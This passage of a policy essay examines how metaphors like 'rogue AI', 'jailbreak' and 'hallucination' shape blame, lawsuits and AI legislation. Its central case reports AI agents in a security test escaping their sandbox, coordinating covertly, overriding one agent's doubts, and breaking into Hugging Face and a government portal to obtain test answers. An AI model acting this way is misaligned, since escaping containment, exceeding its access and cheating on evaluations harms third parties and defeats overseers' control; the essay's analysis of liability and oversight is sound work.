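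The predicted attack never came, so this episode, unlike that of the Morris worm, has no single event that could explain the policy. That makes it more plausible that the comparison influenced policy. But the fear of attacks on power stations had some basis, since hackers cut off electricity to many Ukrainians in December 2015. Officials prepared for one threat and suffered another, but that doesn't prove the metaphor did harm. To show that, a historian would need to find officials who turned down work on election interference because they were preparing for a different kind of attack.

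*Beyond Cyber-Doom*, an earlier essay by Lawson, describes cyber-doom scenarios as the latest version of an old Western fear of "technology-out-of-control". That description could also fit some stories about rogue AI. But OpenAI's agents did get out of their sandbox, whereas the predicted digital catastrophe was still hypothetical in 2016.

### Permission to jailbreak a phone

A 1998 American copyright law forbids bypassing the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including the software on a phone. Congress added what it called a "fail-safe". Under it, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses for three years at a time if the ban is likely to interfere with lawful uses (Federal Register, 2015).

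The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for an exemption for people who jailbreak their phones to install software the manufacturer hasn't approved. Its phrase "freedom of choice" suits the word "jailbreak", which presents the phone's owner as helping somebody out of prison. Apple opposed the request and warned that hackers could use altered phones to attack mobile phone towers. The Library of Congress' *Breaking the Digital Locks* reports that the Librarian announced new exemptions, including one for jailbreaking, on 26 July 2010.

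Officials turned the "jailbreaking" metaphor into a technical question before they answered it, and their reasons had little to do with liberation. Peters (2010), in *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights in RM 2008-8*, pointed out that jailbreaking an iPhone typically changed fewer than 50 bytes out of more than eight million, and treated it as fair use of the software. The exemption described the practice as making programs work together. In its advice for the 2012 round, the U.S. Copyright Office put "jailbreaking" in brackets after a similar description.

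Later decisions also suggest that the word "jailbreak" had little influence. *You Can Jailbreak Phones But Not Tablets*, from the law firm Sunstein, reported that in 2012 the Librarian of Congress allowed people to jailbreak phones but not tablets. The Librarian added tablets in 2015. The word stayed the same, but the evidence and the definition of the devices changed. "Unlocking", which means making a phone work on another company's network, is a much milder term. EFF reported that in 2010 the Copyright Office considered neither practice a copyright problem. But unlocking lost most of its exemption in 2012, and Congress restored it in 2014 after a public petition.

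In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI safety testing asked for an exemption to let researchers bypass controls on generative AI systems to look for bias and other faults. The Librarian refused. The Copyright Office agreed the research was important but thought most obstacles, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their platforms. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't have removed them.

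In 2010, officials gave people permission to jailbreak. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers had jailbroken one of them. The policy changed because "jailbreak" now referred to a stranger getting help with hacking rather than a device owner installing a game, not because of the word itself.

### Which remedies the metaphors suggest

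Scholars have mostly studied security metaphors by asking which remedies they bring to mind. In 2008, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop where participants deliberately tried out comparisons to see what proposals resulted. *Metaphors for Cyber Security*, the workshop report by Thomas Karas and colleagues, describes how comparing computers to a living population led participants to suggest running more varied software, so that one flaw couldn't bring down every machine. Participants who thought about markets wanted to change the incentives for secure behaviour, and those who thought about public health proposed a "cyber wellness" programme.

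A metaphor used this way helps people find ideas, and they can reject the ones that don't work. The comparison with biological variety also applies to the attack on Hugging Face. As Eryk Salvaggio pointed out, OpenAI's 1,200 agents were copies of one model, so they could all share a flaw.

Julia Slupska, in *War, Health and Ecosystem* (2021), argues that describing cybersecurity as war limits the solutions governments consider and makes cooperation between countries harder. She recommends comparing it to public health and ecosystems instead. Josephine Wolff's *Cybersecurity as Metaphor* (2014) also examines how such comparisons affect policy. David Betz and Tim Stevens, in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (2013), are less hopeful about finding a better metaphor. They find that describing the internet as a territory and using the language of disease each fit only up to a point. The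 Michelangelo scare supports their caution, since health language accompanied a panic and a rush to the shops.

The best historical evidence that a word affected policy concerns "cyberspace". In *What's in a Name?* (2021), Jordan Branch traced the word through American military documents. Once the armed forces described computer networks as a space, they could call that space a "domain" of conflict like land, sea and air. It then seemed natural for the military to defend it and to have a command for doing so. Branch shows how officials used this language to argue for a larger military role and for the creation of US Cyber Command. Tracing the word's use and identifying who gained from it makes his account much more convincing than one that only shows a policy followed a popular phrase. But the people who wanted a command chose the language that favoured one, and they might have found other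 arguments.

Experiments could separate the effect of the words from the interests behind them, but few have compared security metaphors directly. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, Gary Brase, Eugene Vasserman and William Hsu (2017) gave people a problem about the probability of a threat, described in terms of computer security, disease, physical security or crime. None of the comparisons consistently helped people reason better than the plain computer-security description. They had small effects on some answers, including how likely people said they were to act. Presenting the numbers as "so many people out of so many" instead of percentages made a much bigger difference. The experiment tested reasoning about risk, not support for laws, but its results agree with research on crime and politics, in which changing a few words usually has little effect.

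### How far a case history can go

Historians, unlike experimenters, can't observe what policy would have been if the film WarGames had not come out in 1983. They also tend to study famous metaphors that preceded important policies rather than metaphors that were soon forgotten, so the published cases probably make metaphors look more powerful than they are. A metaphor may also become popular because a policy already has support, in which case the two will appear together even if neither caused the other.

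Some comparisons within the record partly avoid this problem. The Librarian of Congress ruled differently on jailbreaking phones and jailbreaking tablets, which suggests that the word "jailbreak" didn't decide the matter. The computer-crime bills of the early 1980s allow a similar comparison. At least ten went before Congress in 1983 and 1984, some based on trespass and others on fraud and damage. A historian could check whether members who compared hackers to burglars favoured the trespass bills, and whether more of them did so after *WarGames* came out. If their preferences were the same before and after, the film would have sped up the law without changing its content.

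## Who is held responsible when an AI is said to have acted

The effect of *WarGames* on the law is hard to determine after forty years. The aftermath of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is easier to follow because people have already sued over it and regulators have started asking questions. If words like "rogue" shift blame from companies to machines, the legal and regulatory response should show some evidence of this. For example, companies might argue that the AI acted alone, or officials might hesitate to pursue them.

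### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, but some began leaving notes for one another in an internal system. Late that month, a team at the company noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. In a technical report released with the paper on 26 August, OpenAI adds that an alert on 27 June led its staff to a security test called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit flaws in software. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity then caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

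OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards on its public products, and with models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, to measure the most the models could do. From 8 July, agents got out of their sandbox and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

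Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and publicly named the company's own models on 21 July. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. It counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The independent groups METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

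The attack on Hugging Face didn't raise any agent's score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating. Some had read about the test online and expected the grader to check their method too, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't.

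### One event with two subjects

A reporter could summarize all this with either the agents or the company as the subject.

| | Agents as the subject | Company as the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Description | AI agents escaped from a test, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers, broke in and took data. | OpenAI ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards, carried on after a warning, and broke into Hugging Face. |
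| What it leaves out | Who owned the agents, chose the test and reduced the safeguards. That staff saw signs of trouble in May and June. That OpenAI restarted its tests in July. | That nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. That the agents shared credentials and gave one another orders. That some of them wrote that the attack might be unauthorized. |

Both descriptions are accurate, but both omit that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, including Hugging Face's. Someone who read only the first description wouldn't know whom to sue, while someone who read only the second might think OpenAI had set out to steal from a competitor, a much more serious accusation.

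OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own decisions but attributed the intrusion to its models. In its statement of 21 July, it wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to "extreme lengths", but it used "we" to explain that it ran the test without its usual filters. The title was more favourable to the company than either wording, because it described OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners in addressing a "security incident". In August, OpenAI called the attack a warning about "dangerous actions that no human directed".

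OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". This is the most evasive sentence in its account, because it makes the signals the subject and leaves out the people who saw them. The sentence contains no anthropomorphic words, so an editor who removed all such words from the report would leave it unchanged.

The word "rogue" doesn't appear in the statement of 21 July, although several news outlets attributed it to OpenAI. Fatimah's (2026) headline for the German broadcaster DW was *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* went further, because "blamed" implies that the company was making excuses. Axios's first-day headline was much drier: *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In Fortune, Kahn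 and Forlini (2026) wrote of *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident*, which attributes the incident to the company. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, a blog post addressed to newsrooms, relays a TechCrunch headline about "OpenAI's human mistake", which blamed people directly.

All of these headlines name OpenAI, so the critics' fear that the machine will seem to have no maker doesn't apply well to them. It may apply better to the body of some stories.

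### Four objections to "rogue"

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made the usual objection when he told NPR that describing an agent as acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from the company, even though switching off safeguards is "a human decision". He added that the system "followed specific instructions" in its prompt.

His first point holds up, but the August report contradicts the second. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its task was to attack the test's own target, not Hugging Face, and that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems. It paused, but another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Earlier research on deception shows that a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it believed. Still, nobody could conclude from those lines that the instructions called for the attack. The lines also cast doubt on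 Forlini's July subheading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". She had better evidence for her claim that it wasn't trying to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee told her that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, objects more to the awe in OpenAI's account than to the idea that the agents acted alone. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), published by Lawfare, she writes that the company described its models as so capable that they clawed their way out, and that its "apology doubles as an advertisement". She argues that OpenAI presented an ordinary failure of control as an extraordinary feat by its product, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. She doesn't think it staged the attack. She also quotes Jake Williams, of the security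 firm IANS Research, who thinks that anyone who says "the model escaped the sandbox" is in effect admitting that they built the sandbox wrong.

Klonick concludes that the models got out "because someone left the door open". That seems too simple given OpenAI's later account, which says the agents used previously unknown flaws. (OpenAI has an interest in that version, though outside advisers checked its main findings.) But she could use the same account to make a stronger argument for carelessness than she had in July, because staff saw agents misbehaving weeks before the attack and the company ran the tests again.

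Duke University professor David Hoffman titled his response *A Call for AI Accountability*. According to Cahoon and Sparacino's summary in *AI Governance* (2026), he argues that the attack was a failure of governance, not a "rogue AI" moment, and that companies testing such models need outside oversight and should be required to report incidents.

Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also rejects the idea of a rebellion, but he doesn't blame anyone for the attack. In *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, Mogull (2026) argues that once the safeguards were off, "solve the test" and "break into another company for the answers" became the same instruction. He calls OpenAI's decision to switch them off "a defensible research choice" and says his article isn't about anyone being negligent. He wrote it on 21 July, before the missed warnings became public. Even so, his article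 shows that a writer can reject the idea of a rebellion without holding the company responsible. "It did what we asked" can make the attack sound like an accident that could have happened to anyone.

Mogull advises companies to plan for their own AI systems as if they were hostile insiders. This human comparison is sensible because someone guarding against an insider watches a whole course of conduct. He points out that each step the agents took might have passed a check of individual actions.

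NPR also interviewed Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, who was impressed by how little direction the agents had needed. He compared the test to locking a student in a room with orders to do bad things, then leaving for the weekend. The student gets out and goes to the teacher's house to steal the answer key. This comparison is as human as any in the coverage, yet it makes the teacher look worse than the student.

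### Whom people sued

Nobody has measured how readers of these stories divided the blame, and the experiments on blame for particular events gave mixed results. Legal records are clear, but they show only what institutions did.

Hugging Face itself came closest to excusing OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". PCWPlus' *Nem perelné az OpenAI-t a Hugging Face, de kártérítést szeretne*, a Hungarian report citing his remarks to CNN, said he didn't intend to sue for now. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that he instead wanted complete records of what the models did and $100 million worth of computing power for people building defences. He presented the attack as a problem for the whole field.

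The man who stressed the machine's autonomy didn't sue, as critics of human terms would predict. But he still sent the bill to OpenAI. He also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which had just given his staff special access to its security models, and a lawsuit would have drawn attention to the flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group in New York, sued OpenAI, asking a San Francisco court to bar the company and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants no damages and bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the hack. The group argues in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the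 suit "completely without merit".

The complaint relies on AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and directly addresses the critics' fear. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still use other defences, such as that nobody could have foreseen the harm. According to the complaint, legislators passed the law after warnings that AI could act outside human control. If so, they made companies more responsible for what AI does because they took its autonomy seriously.

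California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarized his claim by saying the company endangered the public "when its agents went rogue". Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents and said OpenAI had tested dangerous technology without enough safeguards. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) put "rogue" in quotation marks. Law360's headline about the earlier suit, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, made the word part of the accusation.

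In these reports, "rogue" describes an AI as it would a dangerous animal whose owner failed to control it. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a wild animal pays for the harm it does, however carefully they kept it. The headline of The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* goes on to compare the AI to a bear. A lawyer who took that comparison literally would have an easier case against OpenAI than one who called the attack a software error, because the victim of an error usually has to prove that somebody was careless. Courts apply a similarly strict rule to ultrahazardous activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026) wants the law to treat advanced AI the same way in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

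According to The Straits Times, OpenAI responded to the attorney general by saying that it was working to address misaligned model activity and that the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab". In that account, the company did not argue that the agents had acted alone, a defence AB 316 would have ruled out. LaCroix and colleagues had warned that the word "misaligned" makes a company's bug sound like everybody's problem. OpenAI's defence spreads responsibility across the industry without assigning any to a machine, and banning the word "rogue" would not prevent it.

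### The missing intent

The main obstacle to the charges Schneier asked about is that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to have acted intentionally. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, set out the main offences in *AI Gone Rogue*. One covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Another covers a person who knowingly transmits code and thereby intentionally causes damage. A third, less demanding offence covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result.

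Cohen and colleagues think that this third offence could fit a company that disables safeguards on a powerful hacking model and runs it with some connection to outside networks. They conclude that both descriptions of the event, "rogue AI" and "human hubris", support liability. This seems too optimistic about a prosecutor's chances. The passage they quote requires only recklessness for the damage, but the access must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff meant their models to attack the targets in a test, but nothing published so far suggests that they meant the models to enter Hugging Face.

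The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same weakness, because the access in both was deliberate. One is the Morris case. In the other, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a software update that unexpectedly damaged a car's system, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

Describing the agents as actors or as tools does not fill this gap. Even if the agents did form an intention to break in, it would not count, because the Act applies to persons and a court looks for a company's intent in the people who work there. If the agents were only tools, the intention would have to come from the people using them, who had a different target in mind. Prosecutors could argue from the warnings in May and June that OpenAI knew its agents were reaching systems they shouldn't and ran them again, but lawyers usually call knowingly taking a risk recklessness rather than intent.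 When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent where an AI system carries out the intrusion.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access" a computer, but the order doesn't change what is illegal. The Act also lets victims sue, but only if someone has violated it, so they would face the same problem, and the obvious victim has decided not to sue.

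LASST avoided the federal Act by using California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to access it. AB 316 stops OpenAI from pleading that the agents acted on their own, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew. Much may therefore depend on the alert of 27 June and how much the staff who saw it understood, because they could have known that agents were misusing an internal system without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face's.

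British law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend unauthorized access. The firm asks whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should become a crime. Legislators wrote these statutes with human hackers in mind.

### Regulators in Washington and Canberra

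Consumer protection law largely doesn't depend on intent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive anyone. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed an investigation begun that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

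The investigation allows a rough comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic had described their failures differently. OpenAI had written about hyperfocused models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. As Cohen and colleagues recount, it attributed this to a "misconfiguration" that had left some tests connected to the internet. The word "misconfiguration" points to whoever set up the tests. The FTC subpoenaed both companies. This can't show that wording made no difference, because the incidents differed in scale and the commission asked about much else. But there is no sign that OpenAI's more vivid account protected it.

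LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that OpenAI has admitted its agents broke into a non-public government portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about the June break-in until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor and called the incident "completely unacceptable".

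The three-month delay helps explain why the company got the blame. People can argue about whether an agent chose to enter a portal, but nobody expects the agent to notify the government afterwards. The duties to monitor, report and apologize fall on people, whatever a journalist calls the agent.

### Hallucinations in court

Courts have had longer to deal with false output from chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

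Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It rejected the argument, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, and this one involved little money, but it is the clearest example of a company that came close to blaming its AI for the AI's output.

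Judges dealing with invented citations have adopted the word "hallucination" but have not accepted it as an excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI, but he fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they hadn't checked the cases and had stood by them after the other side raised questions.

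Penalties have since grown. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment weren't working. In September a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who keeps a public database of such decisions, had recorded more than 500 worldwide by November 2025 and was adding several a day.

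In these cases, the blame goes to the user rather than the company that made the chatbot. Some critics would count that as a failure too, but the metaphor doesn't cause it. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, and would be just as responsible for a careless assistant's errors.

In defamation cases, by contrast, companies have used the idea of hallucination to defend themselves. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the claim was false, and never published it. The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. She also found no evidence of negligence, and ruled that releasing a system known to make mistakes isn't negligent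 in itself, since otherwise a company would be liable for every error.

Google responded similarly in October 2025, when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued it over false statements by its AI. A spokesman said that hallucinations were a well-known issue for all language models, and that Google disclosed the problem and worked to reduce it. OpenAI later told California that misaligned agents, too, were a problem common to the whole technology, and that it was also working on it.

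"Hallucination" may help with this defence, because it makes false statements sound like a condition that chatbots suffer from. But the Georgia ruling didn't depend on the metaphor. The warnings that mattered were plain ones, which a company could have relied on without ever using the word. For example, OpenAI told customers in its terms of use that output might not accurately reflect real people or facts.

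They may protect a company less well when it publishes the statement itself. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted on X that a German campaign group received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. A few months later, journalists who reported Grok's apology as xAI's also attributed the chatbot's words to the company, with less justification.

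One choice of metaphor does seem likely to affect how lawsuits are decided. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* quotes Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, who says that the wave of suits against chatbot makers depends on whether AI models are "more like libraries with information or more like active advisors". A library isn't usually liable for an error in one of its books, whereas a professional adviser can be liable for bad advice. The company will therefore be worse off if judges choose the more human comparison.

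So far, courts and regulators have looked for a person or company with a duty, such as the airline that ran the website, the lawyer who signed the brief or the developer that ran the test. They have mostly ignored the suggestion that the machine is to blame. When companies have avoided liability, as OpenAI did in Georgia, they did so because of warnings and the rules on fault. The intent requirement in hacking laws could also let a company avoid liability.

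This record is incomplete because the suits over Hugging Face are still undecided. OpenAI has not argued in California that an AI acted alone, but the state forbids that argument, so its absence shows little about whether it would work elsewhere. Judges and officials made the decisions described here, and they are trained to ask who owed what to whom. Jurors have no such training and may be more influenced by headlines that describe the AI as the one who acted.

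## Whether the words change what lawmakers regulate

A misleading description could do lasting damage if it reached legislators, because they write new rules, while courts mostly apply existing ones. Critics of human terms fear that lawmakers who hear about runaway agents will want off-switches and rules about control, while those who hear about careless companies will want testing standards, incident reports and liability. Politicians in Washington and London have published enough proposals since July 2026 to check this.

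*Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, an essay of 6 August 2026 from Talos, the networking company Cisco's security research team, makes a similar prediction. It describes three ways to tell the story of agents that got out of their sandboxes. In the first, the agent is a clever, naughty child, and the natural response is a mild rebuke and better "parenting". In the second, the agents are a breeder's brilliant guard dogs that get over the fence and menace local businesses, so people ask whether they can trust the breeder and want strict regulation. The third treats the escape as a chemical leak, which raises questions of negligence, duty of care and compensation for the victims. The author prefers the third and considers such a release a failure of engineering and foresight.

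The essay gives no example of anyone who changed a policy because of a metaphor. It also says that people choose among the three stories based on their existing beliefs. If so, a senator who distrusts AI companies will choose the chemical leak story, and the metaphor will reflect the senator's politics more than it shapes them.

Writing that describes AI as escaping can still direct attention to the company. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compared the attack on Hugging Face to a virus escaping from a laboratory and concluded that the model builders had inadequate controls. The University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026), a short notice for lawyers, used the phrase "runaway AI agents" and then raised the question of who is liable for the harm they do.

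### What the proposals contain

Two of the bills appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its own models as the attackers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) came from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came from the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues.

Stronger bills followed in the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. In Britain, Andy Burnham called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

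The table lists the main measures. Those that stop or limit a machine are in the middle column, and those that make a company test, disclose, submit to checks or pay are on the right.

| Proposal | Fits a runaway machine | Fits a careless company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model; government shutdown orders | Incident reports within 15 days; preserved records; audits after an order; fines |
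| FRONTIER Act, July version | Government power to suspend a model's development or deployment | Published risk plans; yearly outside audits; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government power to block dangerous models | Evaluation by independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Evaluation by independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Emergency halts; limits on how fast capabilities grow; required human oversight | Government evaluators inside companies; safety standards; liability for models' unintended actions |
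| British proposal | Ability to tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Prompt incident reports; independent checks |

Every proposal has entries in both columns, which is not what the prediction implies. Some of the sorting is debatable. The MONITOR Act's licensing could just as well go in the right column, since governments also approve medicines before sale, and nobody expects a medicine to turn against people.

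The sponsors' own language doesn't predict their measures well either. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote in September of "rogue collusive AI agents" and "science fiction come to life", and the remedy he singled out was to place independent monitors inside AI companies. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, described an AI system that "broke out" of its developer's testing environment. She used the escape to argue for "transparency and accountability" from large developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

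The SAFE AI draft is the most awkward case for the critics because it is the strongest of the three autumn proposals on both control and liability. If attention to machines crowded out attention to companies, a bill that was strong on control should be weak on liability. The draft would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would help victims who can't prove the intent that American hacking law requires. Such a clause makes sense only to lawmakers who accept that models do things nobody intended.

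### A kill switch drafted before the news

The best evidence for the critics is the language around the AI Kill Switch Act. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, the office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) wrote that an OpenAI model "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox, and hacked its way into Hugging Face". Two weeks later, Lieu's website carried an article headed *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a headline that uses a metaphor to argue for the remedy.

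However, the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. News of the attack therefore can't have given the drafters the idea of an off-switch, though decades-old stories about rogue machines might have.

The drafters also had a more practical reason. Lieu's office called the June export controls on two Anthropic models an awkward use of the law. Alan Rozenshtein, a senior editor at Lawfare, had argued that export controls were already working as a "de facto kill switch" with serious due-process problems. The bill would create an explicit procedure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours of an order, and the government would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. None of this requires believing that a machine has a will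 of its own. The bill also allows for cutting off a single user who breaks the law, which is a remedy for human misuse.

Some of the bill's supporters explained it without describing AI as rebelling. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted humans to have both hands on the wheel and a foot ready at the brake. Drivers want brakes even in a car they regard as perfectly obedient, so wanting an off-switch is poor evidence that someone has been misled about AI.

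The Kill Switch Act imposes all its duties on companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very expensive model. Fines run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, and depend partly on how culpable the company was.

The bill may not cover the incident its sponsors used to promote it, which is not the mismatch critics predicted. Lieu's office wrote that the bill addresses the problems caused by the OpenAI incident. Yet the bill's definition of a "covered incident" excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so the exclusion may still apply. The sponsors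 wrote the exclusion before they knew about the escape, which is the most likely reason for the mismatch.

### Laws in which an AI decides or deceives

Brookings worried that a statute describing an AI as making a decision would help a company deny responsibility for that decision. Existing laws often use such language, but they usually also name a responsible party.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that make, or are "a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. It required the companies that build and use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Under a Utah law from the same year, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". This wording makes AI the subject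 of the verb, but the company can still be held liable, as under California's AB 316.

The European Union's AI Act likewise defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate outputs, including "decisions". The Act places its duties on "providers", who develop the systems, and "deployers", who use them. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

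One European case did depend on the meaning of "decision". The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". A German credit agency, SCHUFA, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then turned down. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant might not be able to get an explanation from either company. The case closely resembles Brookings' example of the bank and the score of 580, but the effect was the opposite of what Brookings feared, because treating the program's output as a decision made another company answerable for it.

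Human terms can still make a statute hard to interpret, whether or not they change how people imagine AI. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company must report an incident in which a model conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system. No instrument measures a model's intention, so a company and a regulator could argue about it indefinitely. The word "or" limits the damage here, because a regulator who can show that the model hid an action doesn't need to prove an intention.

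The word "goal" is a bigger problem. The bill describes a loss of control as a model pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". OpenAI intended its agents to do well on a test, and they apparently pursued that goal, but by a method OpenAI hadn't intended. The definition also lists examples that would fit better, such as a model subverting a monitoring mechanism, but a company's lawyers could argue that these count only if the model had a goal of its own. The drafters seem to have pictured a machine that turns against its assigned purpose, and a court might decide that the clause doesn't cover one that pursues that purpose too hard. This is the clearest sign in any of the bills that the picture behind "rogue" could affect a rule, and changing a few words would fix the clause.

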